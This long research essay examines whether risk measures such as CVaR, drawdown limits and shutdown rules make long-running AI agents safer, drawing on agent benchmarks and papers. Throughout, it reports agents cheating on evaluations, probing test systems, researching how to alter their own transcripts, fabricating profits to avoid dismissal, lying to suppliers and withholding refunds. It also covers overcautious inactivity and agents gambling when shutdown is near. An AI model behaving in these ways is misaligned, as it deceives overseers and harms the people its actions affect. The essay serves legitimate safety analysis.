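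Some of this behavior may come from training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether models try to satisfy whatever grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They then trained each version on invented documents to teach it that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. An agent with this tendency would presumably treat a risk measure as another grader to satisfy.

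Forbidding one kind of cheating can lead to another, much as a VaR limit moves losses into the worst outcomes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test.

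Asking agents about their own conduct is also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside a task's permitted scope or taking a prohibited action. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the Institute's tests cheated and, when asked afterwards, said the cheating was wrong less than half the time.

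METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the closest evidence on falsified records. It found that OpenAI agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly expected a scorer to check them. If an agent would edit a transcript for this reason, its operator should not trust it to record its own peaks and losses.

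Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When an operator averages the records of many agents, many of those records may therefore be distorted in the same way.

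### More openings or fewer

Path-dependent measures give an agent more ways to improve its score by misreporting. If an agent's reward is the change in its recorded value, errors in the intermediate values cancel out, and the peaked path earns 10 whether its middle value is recorded as 150 or 105. The operator has to verify only the first and last values. The same is true if the objective is the CVaR of the total return. Drawdown depends on every value along the path, so an agent can benefit from understating some and overstating others.

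Maximum drawdown also fails the requirement that a manipulation-proof score add up separate contributions from each period. After a deep fall, an agent can take new risks without increasing its maximum drawdown, as discussed in the section on drawdown. Expected return, by contrast, counts each further loss in full.

But an accurate record of the path can reveal risks that the final totals don't show. Suppose an agent bets 1 on a fair coin, doubles its stake after each loss, and stops after its first win or its sixth loss. It has a 63 in 64 chance of gaining 1 and a 1 in 64 chance of losing 63. A tester who looked only at the final totals of 100 runs would have a 21% chance of seeing only gains. But in one run out of 16 the agent is down by at least 15 at some point, so a tester who recorded drawdowns would almost certainly see a fall of that size. Drawdown gives good warning when losses build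 up gradually, but none for the mimic's bet, which loses everything at once.

Whether drawdown makes gaming easier or harder depends mostly on who keeps the record. An operator can make gaming harder by taking balances directly from a bank, storing the peak where the agent can't change it, and carrying it over from one run to the next. The operator should also check what the agent could still lose on its open commitments, since a record of past values doesn't show this.

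These precautions are practical for a trading account. But the only valuation of a half-finished research project may be the agent's own estimate. A drawdown limit on that estimate could do more harm than good, because it would give the agent a reason to distort the number its operator uses to judge progress.

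## Agents that do not bear losses beyond their own termination

An agent with limited liability can escape part of a loss without misreporting anything. If its run ends when its budget is gone, it can lose no more than that budget, so risky actions look better to it as the budget shrinks. In the first section, a budget of 50 raised the apparent average of policy A from 5 to 7. A budget of 10 raises that average to 9, where it would stay even if the loss were 9,000 instead of 90.

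A small budget can also make an agent cautious, because the agent earns nothing more once the budget runs out. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the budget and how much of the run is left.

### A budget that limits losses

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out when each effect wins. They extend the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues to an agent that already knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. A reward r changes the budget from b to

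b′ = b + max(−b, r),

so the budget never falls below zero, and the run stops when it reaches zero. The agent therefore experiences the clipped reward max(−b, r) instead of r. With budget b at step t, its expected future reward is

vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, r)] + Σ P(b′ | b) vₜ₊₁(b′), summed over positive budgets b′.

The expected clipped reward favors risk, because it leaves out losses beyond the budget. The sum of later rewards favors caution, because the agent collects them only if it survives. The agent maximizes expected return, so both effects come from the stopping rule and not from a built-in attitude to risk.

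The paper's example is an assistant whose reward is the user's satisfaction. The user ends the conversation if total satisfaction runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme, very detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
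| Extreme answer | 10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one step left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. With one step left, the extreme answer looks best to the assistant at any budget below 50, so the incentive also affects agents that aren't close to running out.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest true average, and that the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. They also prove that an agent with a small budget and a long horizon prefers the action most likely to keep it running, even if that action earns much less. If the agent has a small budget and few steps left, it chooses whichever action has the best upside and ignores how bad its bad outcomes are. In the assistant example, an agent with a small budget gives extreme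 answers when the horizon is 100 steps, but when it is 200 the agent asks for detail instead and builds up trust slowly.

An agent that works for a month may still have too short a horizon to be safe. Its principal may care about the following year, but every run has a last day, and the agent may plan only a few steps ahead to save computation. Lengthening the horizon helps slowly if the safer action improves survival only a little. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra steps needed is inversely proportional to that improvement.

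### Why a heavier penalty does not help

Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to a million would not stop the extreme answers. An assistant with a budget of 10 loses 10 under either penalty, so the extreme answer still averages 9.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that rewards can rule out a bad outcome if the agent has another action that shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. The designer can then raise the reward for the other action's outcomes until the agent prefers it. Only asking for detail leaves the user neutral, so with one step left, a bonus of just over 8 for neutral users would make the assistant ask. The user then gets a question where a moderate answer would have been more useful. A bonus for satisfied users would backfire, since the extreme answer satisfies them slightly more often. (Paying the assistant for mildly dissatisfied users would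 work too, but no designer would want that.)

This result assumes that every penalty passes through the agent's budget. A designer who controls the training program can subtract the full loss from the return even when the run ends, and the extreme answer then averages 4.5 again. The problem remains if the loss is missing from the training record, for example because a customer discovers the damage after the agent has stopped. It also remains for a language model prompted to maximize its final balance.

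### Five language models and two coins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five language models a small version of the problem. A player starts with $1. In each round, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops if the player runs out of money. Each model had to choose the first coin for a player described in the prompt as rational and wanting to maximize expected returns.

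If a bankrupt player owes nothing, starting with gold is the right choice in a three-round game, with an average final balance of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. In a ten-round game silver is better, with $11 against $10 for gold.

| Models and instructions | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, with time to reason | gold | silver |
| The same models, told to answer fast | silver | not tested |
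| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length | silver | silver |

The choices fit the theory and suggest that models exploit limited liability only when they reason long enough to detect it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues warn that these results are illustrations, not statistically significant evidence.

The models' explanations support the theory less than their choices do. OpenAI's o3 pointed out that a loss stops at zero, and its figures for the three-round game are correct. Claude wrote that a loss would leave the player with −$9. If the player owed that money, silver would be better, so Claude's choice of gold doesn't follow from its description of the game. In the ten-round game, Gemini subtracted the full $10 for a loss in the last round, although it had not done so in the three-round game. The prompt doesn't specify whether a bankrupt player owes the difference. A model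 that picks gold is also following its instructions, so the test shows competence at the game more than any tendency to gamble with a principal's money.

### Traders who ignore extreme losses

In finance, the usual response to a reckless trader is a risk limit. But some traders mind each further unit of loss less than the one before, as a trader might who would lose the same job whether the bank lost a million or a billion. Armstrong and Brigo (2017) prove in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* that VaR and CVaR limits make no difference to the utility such a trader can reach in typical complete markets, where anyone can buy or sell a contract with any payoff.

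The proof uses a trade that produces a steady gain in almost every case and an enormous loss in the rest. Suppose the trader wants to gain 100, and CVaR at the 5% tail level may not fall below −10. Each trade in this table exactly meets the limit.

| Chance of loss | Size of loss | CVaR at 5% | Average square root of loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | −10 | 0.21 | 2,025 |
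| 0.1% | 5,400 | −10 | 0.07 | 29,160 |
| 0.001% | 549,900 | −10 | 0.007 | about 3 million |

For the trade with a 1% chance of loss, the worst 5% of cases are the 1% that lose 450 and 4% that gain 100, so CVaR at 5% is (−4.5 + 4)/0.05 = −10. CVaR weights a loss by its probability, so it stays the same if the loss is much larger but correspondingly rarer. VaR at 5% does not reflect any of the three losses. If the trader's dislike of a loss grows only with its square root, the trader prefers the trade with the rarest and largest loss.

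A limit on the average squared loss would stop this, because that average keeps growing as the loss becomes rarer and larger. It is a limit on expected utility, using a concave utility function that counts only losses. Armstrong and Brigo show that any power above 1 works, not only squaring, in the standard Black–Scholes model of stock and option prices. If a series of trades raises the trader's expected utility without bound, the risk manager's expected utility falls without bound. A limit on expected loss did restrain the VaR investor in the previous section, but that investor already disliked large losses.

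### What the market has to supply

The trader in the table earns the 100 by selling insurance against a crash. For the trade to need no money up front, the insurance must sell for about 18 times its average payout. In the Black–Scholes model, this ratio rises without limit as the crash becomes rarer, so insurance against a rare enough crash will always sell for that much.

However, the ratio rises slowly. It reaches 18 only for crashes with a probability below one in a trillion, assuming stocks have a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, and nobody trades insurance against such crashes. Armstrong and Brigo concede that complete markets are an idealization and that real results would be very bad rather than infinitely bad.

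*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) drops the assumption of a complete market. It traces the failure to positive homogeneity, one of the four properties of a coherent measure. Suppose a portfolio costs nothing, has a measured risk of zero or less, and might make money. Doubling it also doubles its measured risk, which therefore stays at zero or less, so a trader can keep doubling it without reaching the limit. Armstrong and Brigo prove that a limit based on a coherent measure fails to restrain a risk-neutral trader with limited liability if and only if the market offers such a portfolio.

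Whether such portfolios exist depends on the market. If all returns are normally distributed, a CVaR limit at 1% fails only when the best available Sharpe ratio over the period exceeds about 2.7, which is unrealistic for a year or less. Armstrong and Brigo also examined bid and ask prices for S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014. Under two fat-tailed models of the index, such portfolios existed on all five days at tail levels below 0.4%, so a limit at 1% would also have failed. This result depended heavily on the choice of model. Expected-utility limits, by contrast, fail in such a market only if it offers a profit with no risk of loss.

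Most software agents cannot sell crash insurance, but a coding agent may be able to exchange frequent small failures for a rare huge one, for instance by skipping slow routine backups. If the agent doesn't bear the huge loss, a CVaR limit may not stop it.

### Limits that apply at every moment

These negative results concern a limit on the final outcome, but banks check their traders' positions at least daily. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) therefore studies a risk manager who recalculates VaR or CVaR continuously. The manager assumes the trader will hold the current position for a short window and requires the risk over that window to stay within the limit.

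If the limit is strict enough, it caps the size of the position. A trader who trades only the stock then can't produce the extreme payoffs in the table, because producing them can require enormous stock positions just before the payoff is settled. The limit binds if and only if the stock's Sharpe ratio is below a constant that depends on the window, the tail level and the interest rate. For CVaR at 1%, a window of 30 trading days and an interest rate of zero, the constant is about 7.7, far above the Sharpe ratio of any ordinary stock. The permitted amount of risk determines the size of the cap but doesn't affect whether the limit binds.

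A loose cap on risk can still be harmful. In one example, a risk-averse manager gains slightly from letting a trader take small positions, but once the permitted risk exceeds about 130% of the initial capital, the manager would be better off if the trader did nothing.

The cap also doesn't remove the desire to gamble. When the stock has no expected gain, the trader holds no stock if the account is above a certain level and the largest permitted position if it is below, which is always the case for a trader with losses.

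The limit fails again if the trader can buy and sell options, because the trader can choose a contract that loses heavily only in events too rare to count, and replace it whenever the market moves and the risk approaches the limit. Armstrong and colleagues suggest limits on expected utility, or stress tests that examine specific disasters. Frequent checks on an AI agent should help if it builds up risk gradually and visibly, as with a series of orders, but they will help less if a single action can create a large hidden commitment.

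### Shutdown rules as boundaries

An operator who enforces a drawdown or ruin limit by ending the run creates a boundary where limited liability takes effect. Suppose the operator shuts an agent down if its value falls below 80% of its peak, and the agent's score cannot fall below that floor. The agent's peak is 1,000, and for its last task it can choose policy B, which always gains 3, or a variant of policy A that loses 190 instead of 90. The variant averages zero, so B is better.

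At its peak the agent is 200 above the floor, so it counts the loss of 190 in full and chooses B. If its value has fallen to 820, it counts only the first 20 of that loss. It then values the variant at 8.5 and chooses it, although a loss would leave the principal with 630. The rule makes the agent take more risk after a loss, when a drawdown limit is supposed to make it take less. Gamblers who need to reach a target in an unfavorable game have a similar reason to play boldly, but this agent does so even without a target.

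Earlier in the run, the prospect of shutdown deters gambling. For an agent that would follow B on every later task, trying the variant once at 820 is worthwhile only if 36 or fewer tasks remain afterward. Most of the gambling should therefore occur when an agent is close to both its limit and its deadline.

Restricting what the agent can do as it approaches the floor is a better way to enforce the limit. Under Hsieh's rule, the agent at 820 could not choose the variant, because the variant could lose more than the 20 that remain. Shutdown can still be a last resort, provided that the agent's score includes the full loss. An agent with no safe action left should be able to hand the task back to its operator for a modest reward. This is the kind of separate, harmless alternative that Jarne Ornia and colleagues' result requires. If the reward is too large, however, the agent will hand over tasks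 it could have finished.

A dismissal rule can also encourage false reports. In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four language models managed a company's accounts after being told that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. Each model ran five times, and all reported profits correctly in the two profitable years. In the three loss-making years, they invented profits in up to 80% of runs and often overwrote the original data. Because the threat applied in every year, comparing profitable and loss-making years can't separate its effect from a general tendency to avoid reporting losses.

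### How to test for gambling near a limit

A test needs to vary the agents' budgets and remaining time. In some runs, the agent's score should count losses only up to the shutdown boundary, and in others it should count the whole loss. If limited liability causes extra risk-taking, the effect should appear mainly when the budget is small, little time is left and losses beyond the boundary don't count. If counting the full loss cuts the share of risky choices from 30% to 15%, about 120 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

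Language models may also gamble for other reasons. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that after a loss, some models playing slot machines began trying to win back their original stake and raised their bets sharply. An experiment to separate this loss-chasing from limited liability should start some agents with a small budget and let others fall to the same budget through losses. Loss-chasing would make the agents with earlier losses take more risks, whereas limited liability would affect both groups equally.

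The test should also check whether agents know how much budget they have left, because an agent that doesn't realize it is near the boundary can't be exploiting it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between agents' capability and how well they tracked their budgets.

Existing benchmarks have some of the features needed to test the effect of a shutdown rule. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents manage a simulated company's finances and must keep it in business. The best model survived in 80% of runs and four others in only 20%, so many runs would come close to failure. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) ran agents for 30 periods with rising performance targets, alongside matched runs with fixed targets. The same design could compare runs with and without a shutdown rule. Runs without the rule are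 needed because agents can break limits for reasons unrelated to their own termination. In the paper's single-decision tests, which involved no shutdown threat, two of the eight models broke a position limit in 92% and 94% of cases when given only a return target, although none did when a user explicitly asked them to.

Operators could run a milder version on deployed agents by randomly assigning them slightly different drawdown floors, such as 78% and 82% of the peak. They could then compare how much risk agents take when they have the same balance, past peak and time left. If agents closer to their floors take more risk, the shutdown rule is causing it, because nothing else differs between the groups. If they still do so after the operator starts subtracting the full loss from their scores, limited liability is not the explanation.

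## What has been tried with language-model agents

A risk measure can improve an agent's bad runs only if they happen because the agent takes too much risk. It is much less useful if the agent forgot an order or stopped working. The best evidence on how long-running language-model agents fail comes from simulated businesses, in which the agent has money to lose and the run ends early if it can't pay its bills.

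### A vending machine in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. It used a sub-agent for physical tasks such as stocking the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, scored by final net worth, which included unsold goods at cost. One person also completed a single run for comparison.

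| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Most collapses began when the agent mistakenly assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. It then told the sub-agent to restock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model declared the business closed and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as theft. In o3-mini's worst run, the model typed out its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages instead of executing them.

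Backlund and Petersson considered whether sales stopped because the agents ran out of memory. Across nine models, the day sales stopped was barely correlated (0.17) with the day the model's memory filled up, so this can't be the whole explanation.

In these collapses, the agents misjudged their situation rather than losing bets. When Sonnet contacted the FBI, it had lost $24 of its $500, or less than 5%, so even a strict drawdown limit would not have stopped the run. A limit on the probability of ruin would not have helped either, because Sonnet was wrong about what counted as ruin. It believed that ten days without sales would end the run. In another case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance.

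Backlund and Petersson removed the danger of bankruptcy by running GPT-4o mini without the daily fee, but the agent sold no more than before. If that danger had been limiting sales, they should have risen. The agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of working.

Ordinary training already strongly rewards fixing such failures. Two of Sonnet's five runs ended with no more than the initial $500, so the other three must have averaged at least $3,370. If the two failed runs had done as well as the others, the overall average would have been about half again as high, so fixing them improves both the average and the worst case. Training on CVaR would give the failed runs more weight and might correct the mistake sooner. But several models had runs with no sales at all, and if the worst runs all end with nearly the same balance, the agent may learn little from comparing them. Greenberg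 and colleagues found this problem, blindness to success, in their maze.

### A full year in 2026

*Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, so unsold goods don't count.

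The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten consecutive days. An agent that did nothing would use up its $500 in 250 days and be shut down soon afterward. Doing nothing therefore guarantees ruin in this simulation, although it is often the easiest way to satisfy a limit on ruin.

Scores have risen substantially since 2025. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, almost four times the best score.

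Andon Labs also publishes a spread for each model's average over five runs. The last column of this table is a rough calculation of CVaR at the 5% tail level. It assumes that the spread is the standard deviation between runs and that results are normally distributed.

| Model | Average balance | Spread | Implied average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | $13,300 |
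| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | $6,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | ± $373 | $6,600 |

On these assumptions, Opus 5 earns much more than Terra on average but hardly more in its worst runs. Astra's worst runs would still earn more than the average run of either other model. For an operator choosing between these models, competence matters more than the choice between the mean and CVaR.

The normal distribution may well be wrong, because it leaves out the sudden collapses of 2025. Five runs are also too few to show that collapses have disappeared, because a model that collapsed in 20% of runs would still have a 33% chance of getting through five runs without one.

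One recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, came twelfth with $9,628, partly because it was too cautious. It suspected that it was being tested, and took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the weak result, since Fable also bargained badly and lost track of things. Training this model to do better in its worst runs could easily make it order even less.

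### Too much risk or too little activity

Agents that run online shops have shown similar problems. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates a year of e-commerce using 98,843 real product records. The agent chooses what to sell, sets prices and manages cash. Some consequences of its decisions, such as refunds, bad reviews and penalties, arrive much later. Across 48 runs with eight models, the best combination of model and agent software ended with net assets equal to 27.3% of the human participants' average.

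Some agents gradually stopped acting, and others monitored less and less of the business or failed to respond to delayed feedback. Some also saved a wrong assumption in their notes and kept relying on it. None of these failures involves a large gamble. The 48 runs cover eight models, each with two kinds of agent software, so there are only three runs per combination, far too few to estimate a tail.

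Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, an experiment with real money, shows how a score based on losses can reward inactivity. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. The rules allowed no human help and required each business to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that spent nothing would have scored better on losses.

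| Model | Average loss | Largest loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $311 | 1 |

Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. An agent that left the money in the bank would have beaten all three. Astra would rank first over the 77 hours by expected return, CVaR or drawdown, although CVaR at a low tail level would place Gemini above Fable because of Fable's $503 loss. Inactivity therefore wins more because of the short horizon than because of the choice of measure. A new business usually has to spend money before it earns any, and 77 hours is too short to tell a sensible investment from waste.

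The business simulations suggest that inactivity and false beliefs are more common problems than reckless bets. A tail objective changes which action an agent prefers, but it doesn't correct false beliefs about, for example, whether an order has arrived. It might also make inactivity worse if the agent pays no fee for waiting.

Agents do take excessive risk in other settings. In tests by Ling and colleagues, for example, two models usually broke a position limit. A tail objective might help there, although an explicit request from the user was enough in those tests.

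Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by replaying a failed run from just before it went wrong and correcting the agent's beliefs, for example by telling it that an order is still in transit. If the agent then recovers, it failed because it was mistaken about its situation. If it still spends nearly all its cash with one untested supplier, it is taking too much risk, and training on the worst runs would be worth trying.

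### Training on the worst replies

No published experiment appears to have trained a general-purpose language-model agent against drawdown or ruin over long runs, and one reason may be the price. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. A 95% chance of seeing a 1% event at least once requires 299 runs, which would cost about $31,000 with Sol or $242,000 with Astra before any training.

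The closest work on general-purpose models applies CVaR to single replies. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Ordinary RLHF maximizes the average reward, so many good replies can offset a few harmful ones. In 2024 Chaudhary and colleagues proposed a risk-averse version that samples replies, ranks them by reward and learns from the lowest. Each tail level requires a separately trained model.

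*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, trains one model for a whole range of tail levels. The user chooses α when asking for a reply. The objective is

the average over prompts of CVaR(α) of {reward − β × log(π(reply)/π₀(reply))},

where π(reply) and π₀(reply) are the probabilities of the reply under the new model and the original one. The second term, with strength β, discourages the new model from drifting too far from the original.

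Training uses the formula with a target b from the first section. A small network predicts the best target for each prompt and tail level, and the score of a reply with adjusted reward G is

b − max(b − G, 0)/α.

Suppose the target is 2 and α is 25%. Replies with rewards of 3 and 5 both score 2, because the score is capped at the target. Each unit below the target subtracts 1/α, or 4, from the score, so a reply with a reward of 1 scores −2 and one with a reward of −2 scores −14. Training therefore pushes hardest against the worst replies.

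The study compared two ways of giving the model a tail level, α. One put the number in the prompt. The other used α to control a mixture of several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters, and this proved more reliable. The resulting model performed about as well as models trained separately for each tail level. It also remained adjustable at levels within the training range that were not used in training, where it matched or beat the alternatives on the worst replies. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards, and the largest model tested was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

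An adjustable tail level would be useful for a long-running agent because its operator could ask for more caution before an irreversible step. But the method applies to each reply separately, and its objective does not include total spending, so a thousand orders that each look harmless can still exhaust a budget.

The objective also takes an ordinary average over prompts. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always leads to dangerous advice, and the others never do. For that prompt, CVaR equals the plain average at every tail level because all the replies are equally bad, so the prompt has the same small weight as in ordinary training. The method gives extra protection against occasional bad replies to a given prompt, but not against rare prompts that reliably produce them.

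### Trading agents and drawdown

Researchers have tried drawdown penalties mainly on trading agents, whose account balance is the running value needed to calculate drawdown. In some of these systems, the language model only reads the news, and a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning decides what to buy and sell.

In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, GPT-4o rated news about 30 Nasdaq stocks for sentiment, risk and two other qualities, and an agent trained with PPO used these ratings and prices to trade. Its reward included the penalty on squared drawdown mentioned in the section on drawdown. The agent trained on data from 2013 to 2018, then traded through 2019–2023.

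| Strategy | Total return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with drawdown penalty | 190% | 42.5% |
| Equal amounts of every stock, bought and held | 244% | 36.7% |

The agent earned less than the passive portfolio and had a deeper drawdown. The passive portfolio is a different strategy, not the same agent trained without the drawdown penalty, so this result doesn't show that such penalties are useless.

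The published reward also raises doubts about what the agent learned. Each day's reward is the gain as a fraction of starting wealth, multiplied by 0.0001, minus 0.1 times the squared drawdown. A single day at a 5% drawdown therefore subtracts 0.00025, while the agent's total gain over the five test years adds only 0.00019. An agent that maximized this reward would hold cash almost all the time. The trained agent didn't, so either training failed or the program used a different scale. If it measured gains in dollars on a $1 million account, for instance, the penalty would be negligible. In either case, the study is a poor test of a well-chosen penalty.

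*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026) uses stronger safeguards because a standard trading agent ignored a language model's warnings and followed price trends instead. The system filters out unreliable warnings, penalizes the agent for dangerous exposure and adds a circuit breaker that forces it to sell its assets. On Nasdaq data, these changes reduced the maximum drawdown from 58.4% to 56.1% and increased returns.

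That improvement is very small. An account that peaked at 100 would fall to 43.9 instead of 41.6, and a gap this small in one market's history could be due to chance. The result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a circuit breaker, which helps only if it triggers before most of the loss. Under Hsieh's rule from the section on drawdown, the worst possible loss from each action can't exceed the remaining surplus, so the limit doesn't depend on predicting a crash.

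A third approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it reports on its own risks. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, built a simulator in which language models propose trades. A separate risk program can reduce or block a trade, and the model then receives a report explaining why. To test whether the report's content mattered, Xue gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, true reports, placebo reports or no reports.

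True reports improved returns for some models and made others' confidence more accurate, but in some cases the models earned more over a short period with placebo reports or no report. False warnings of severe risk could make models too conservative, so whoever writes the reports has considerable influence over the agent. The main comparison covered about a year of weekly decisions on a stock index and two cryptocurrencies, which is a short record for judging rare losses.

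In another test, two models divided money among 51 stocks every hour for about a week of trading. They justified each purchase with a story about that company and overlooked that some of their holdings tended to rise and fall together. The risk program had to cut these positions. The models didn't seem to notice the danger, so this looks more like a lack of skill than a preference for risk. A separate program that enforces a limit can still contain such a mistake, which is a practical advantage over training the agent to prefer less risk.

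Xue also found that the models' written plans changed and became less varied before large drawdowns. A monitor might use this as an early warning, but operators would first need to know how often it gave false alarms.

### From small gambles to astronomical stakes

The most encouraging experiment concerns concave utility. Forethought hopes that caution learned from small gambles would discourage a misaligned AI from trying to seize control. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such caution carries over to much larger gambles. They trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously at low stakes, then offered it a safe option labeled "Cooperate" when the stakes were up to 98 orders of magnitude higher.

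| Method | Rate of choosing the safe option |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |
| Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, or a method called tie training | about 70% |

Similar effects appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from two other families. This suggests that the models learned something more general than how to answer questions about small sums.

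A rate of 70% is still far too low for a safeguard. A model that made ten such choices independently would choose the safe option all ten times in only about 3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the effect is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

In a separate experiment, they trained a reward model to score reasoning about risk. It scored well-calibrated caution higher than either risk neutrality or excessive caution in 99.6% of comparisons. This is useful because a training signal that favored the safest answer would teach an agent to refuse worthwhile risks. But recognizing good reasoning in a comparison is easier than acting on it through months of work.

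A model's choices between written gambles may also poorly predict how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real. Fable 5.2 treated a year of running a business as an exam, and a capable model could easily suspect that an offer involving astronomical sums is one too. A misaligned model would then have a reason to pick the safe answer just to pass.

The experiment doesn't test path dependence, because each gamble is a single choice with no earlier gains or losses to remember. Researchers could adapt the design to drawdown by training agents to respect a limit in simulated weeks with small budgets, then testing them in simulated years with large budgets. They would need to check whether the agents still tracked their past peak after thousands of messages, which caution alone would not help them do.

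### Losses that fall on other people

Even in a year-long run with a low drawdown, an agent can do damage that its score doesn't measure. Andon Labs examined how three models behaved in Vending-Bench 2 and found that all three deceived suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

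Each of these actions raises the agent's balance or keeps it from falling. Expected return therefore rewards them, and so does CVaR, because it is applied only to the agent's own account. METR's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes a more serious case in which agents harmed a third party. Such harm may not appear in an agent's own returns.

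A drawdown limit could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent has $410, must stay above a floor of $400, and owes a customer a $15 refund. Paying the refund would breach the limit, so an agent that treats the floor as absolute must refuse. The people who deal with the agent would then be most likely to lose out when it was already near its floor. A designer could avoid this by having the agent set aside money for expected refunds when it makes a sale, so that the debt already counts against the agent's value.

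An agent can score highly without behaving badly. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than all three of these models. But training can take account of an agent's lies only if someone detects them. Andon Labs counts a false statement about prices as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Applying this standard requires the agent's full record. A supplier who is emailed a false price sees only that price, and may never know to complain.
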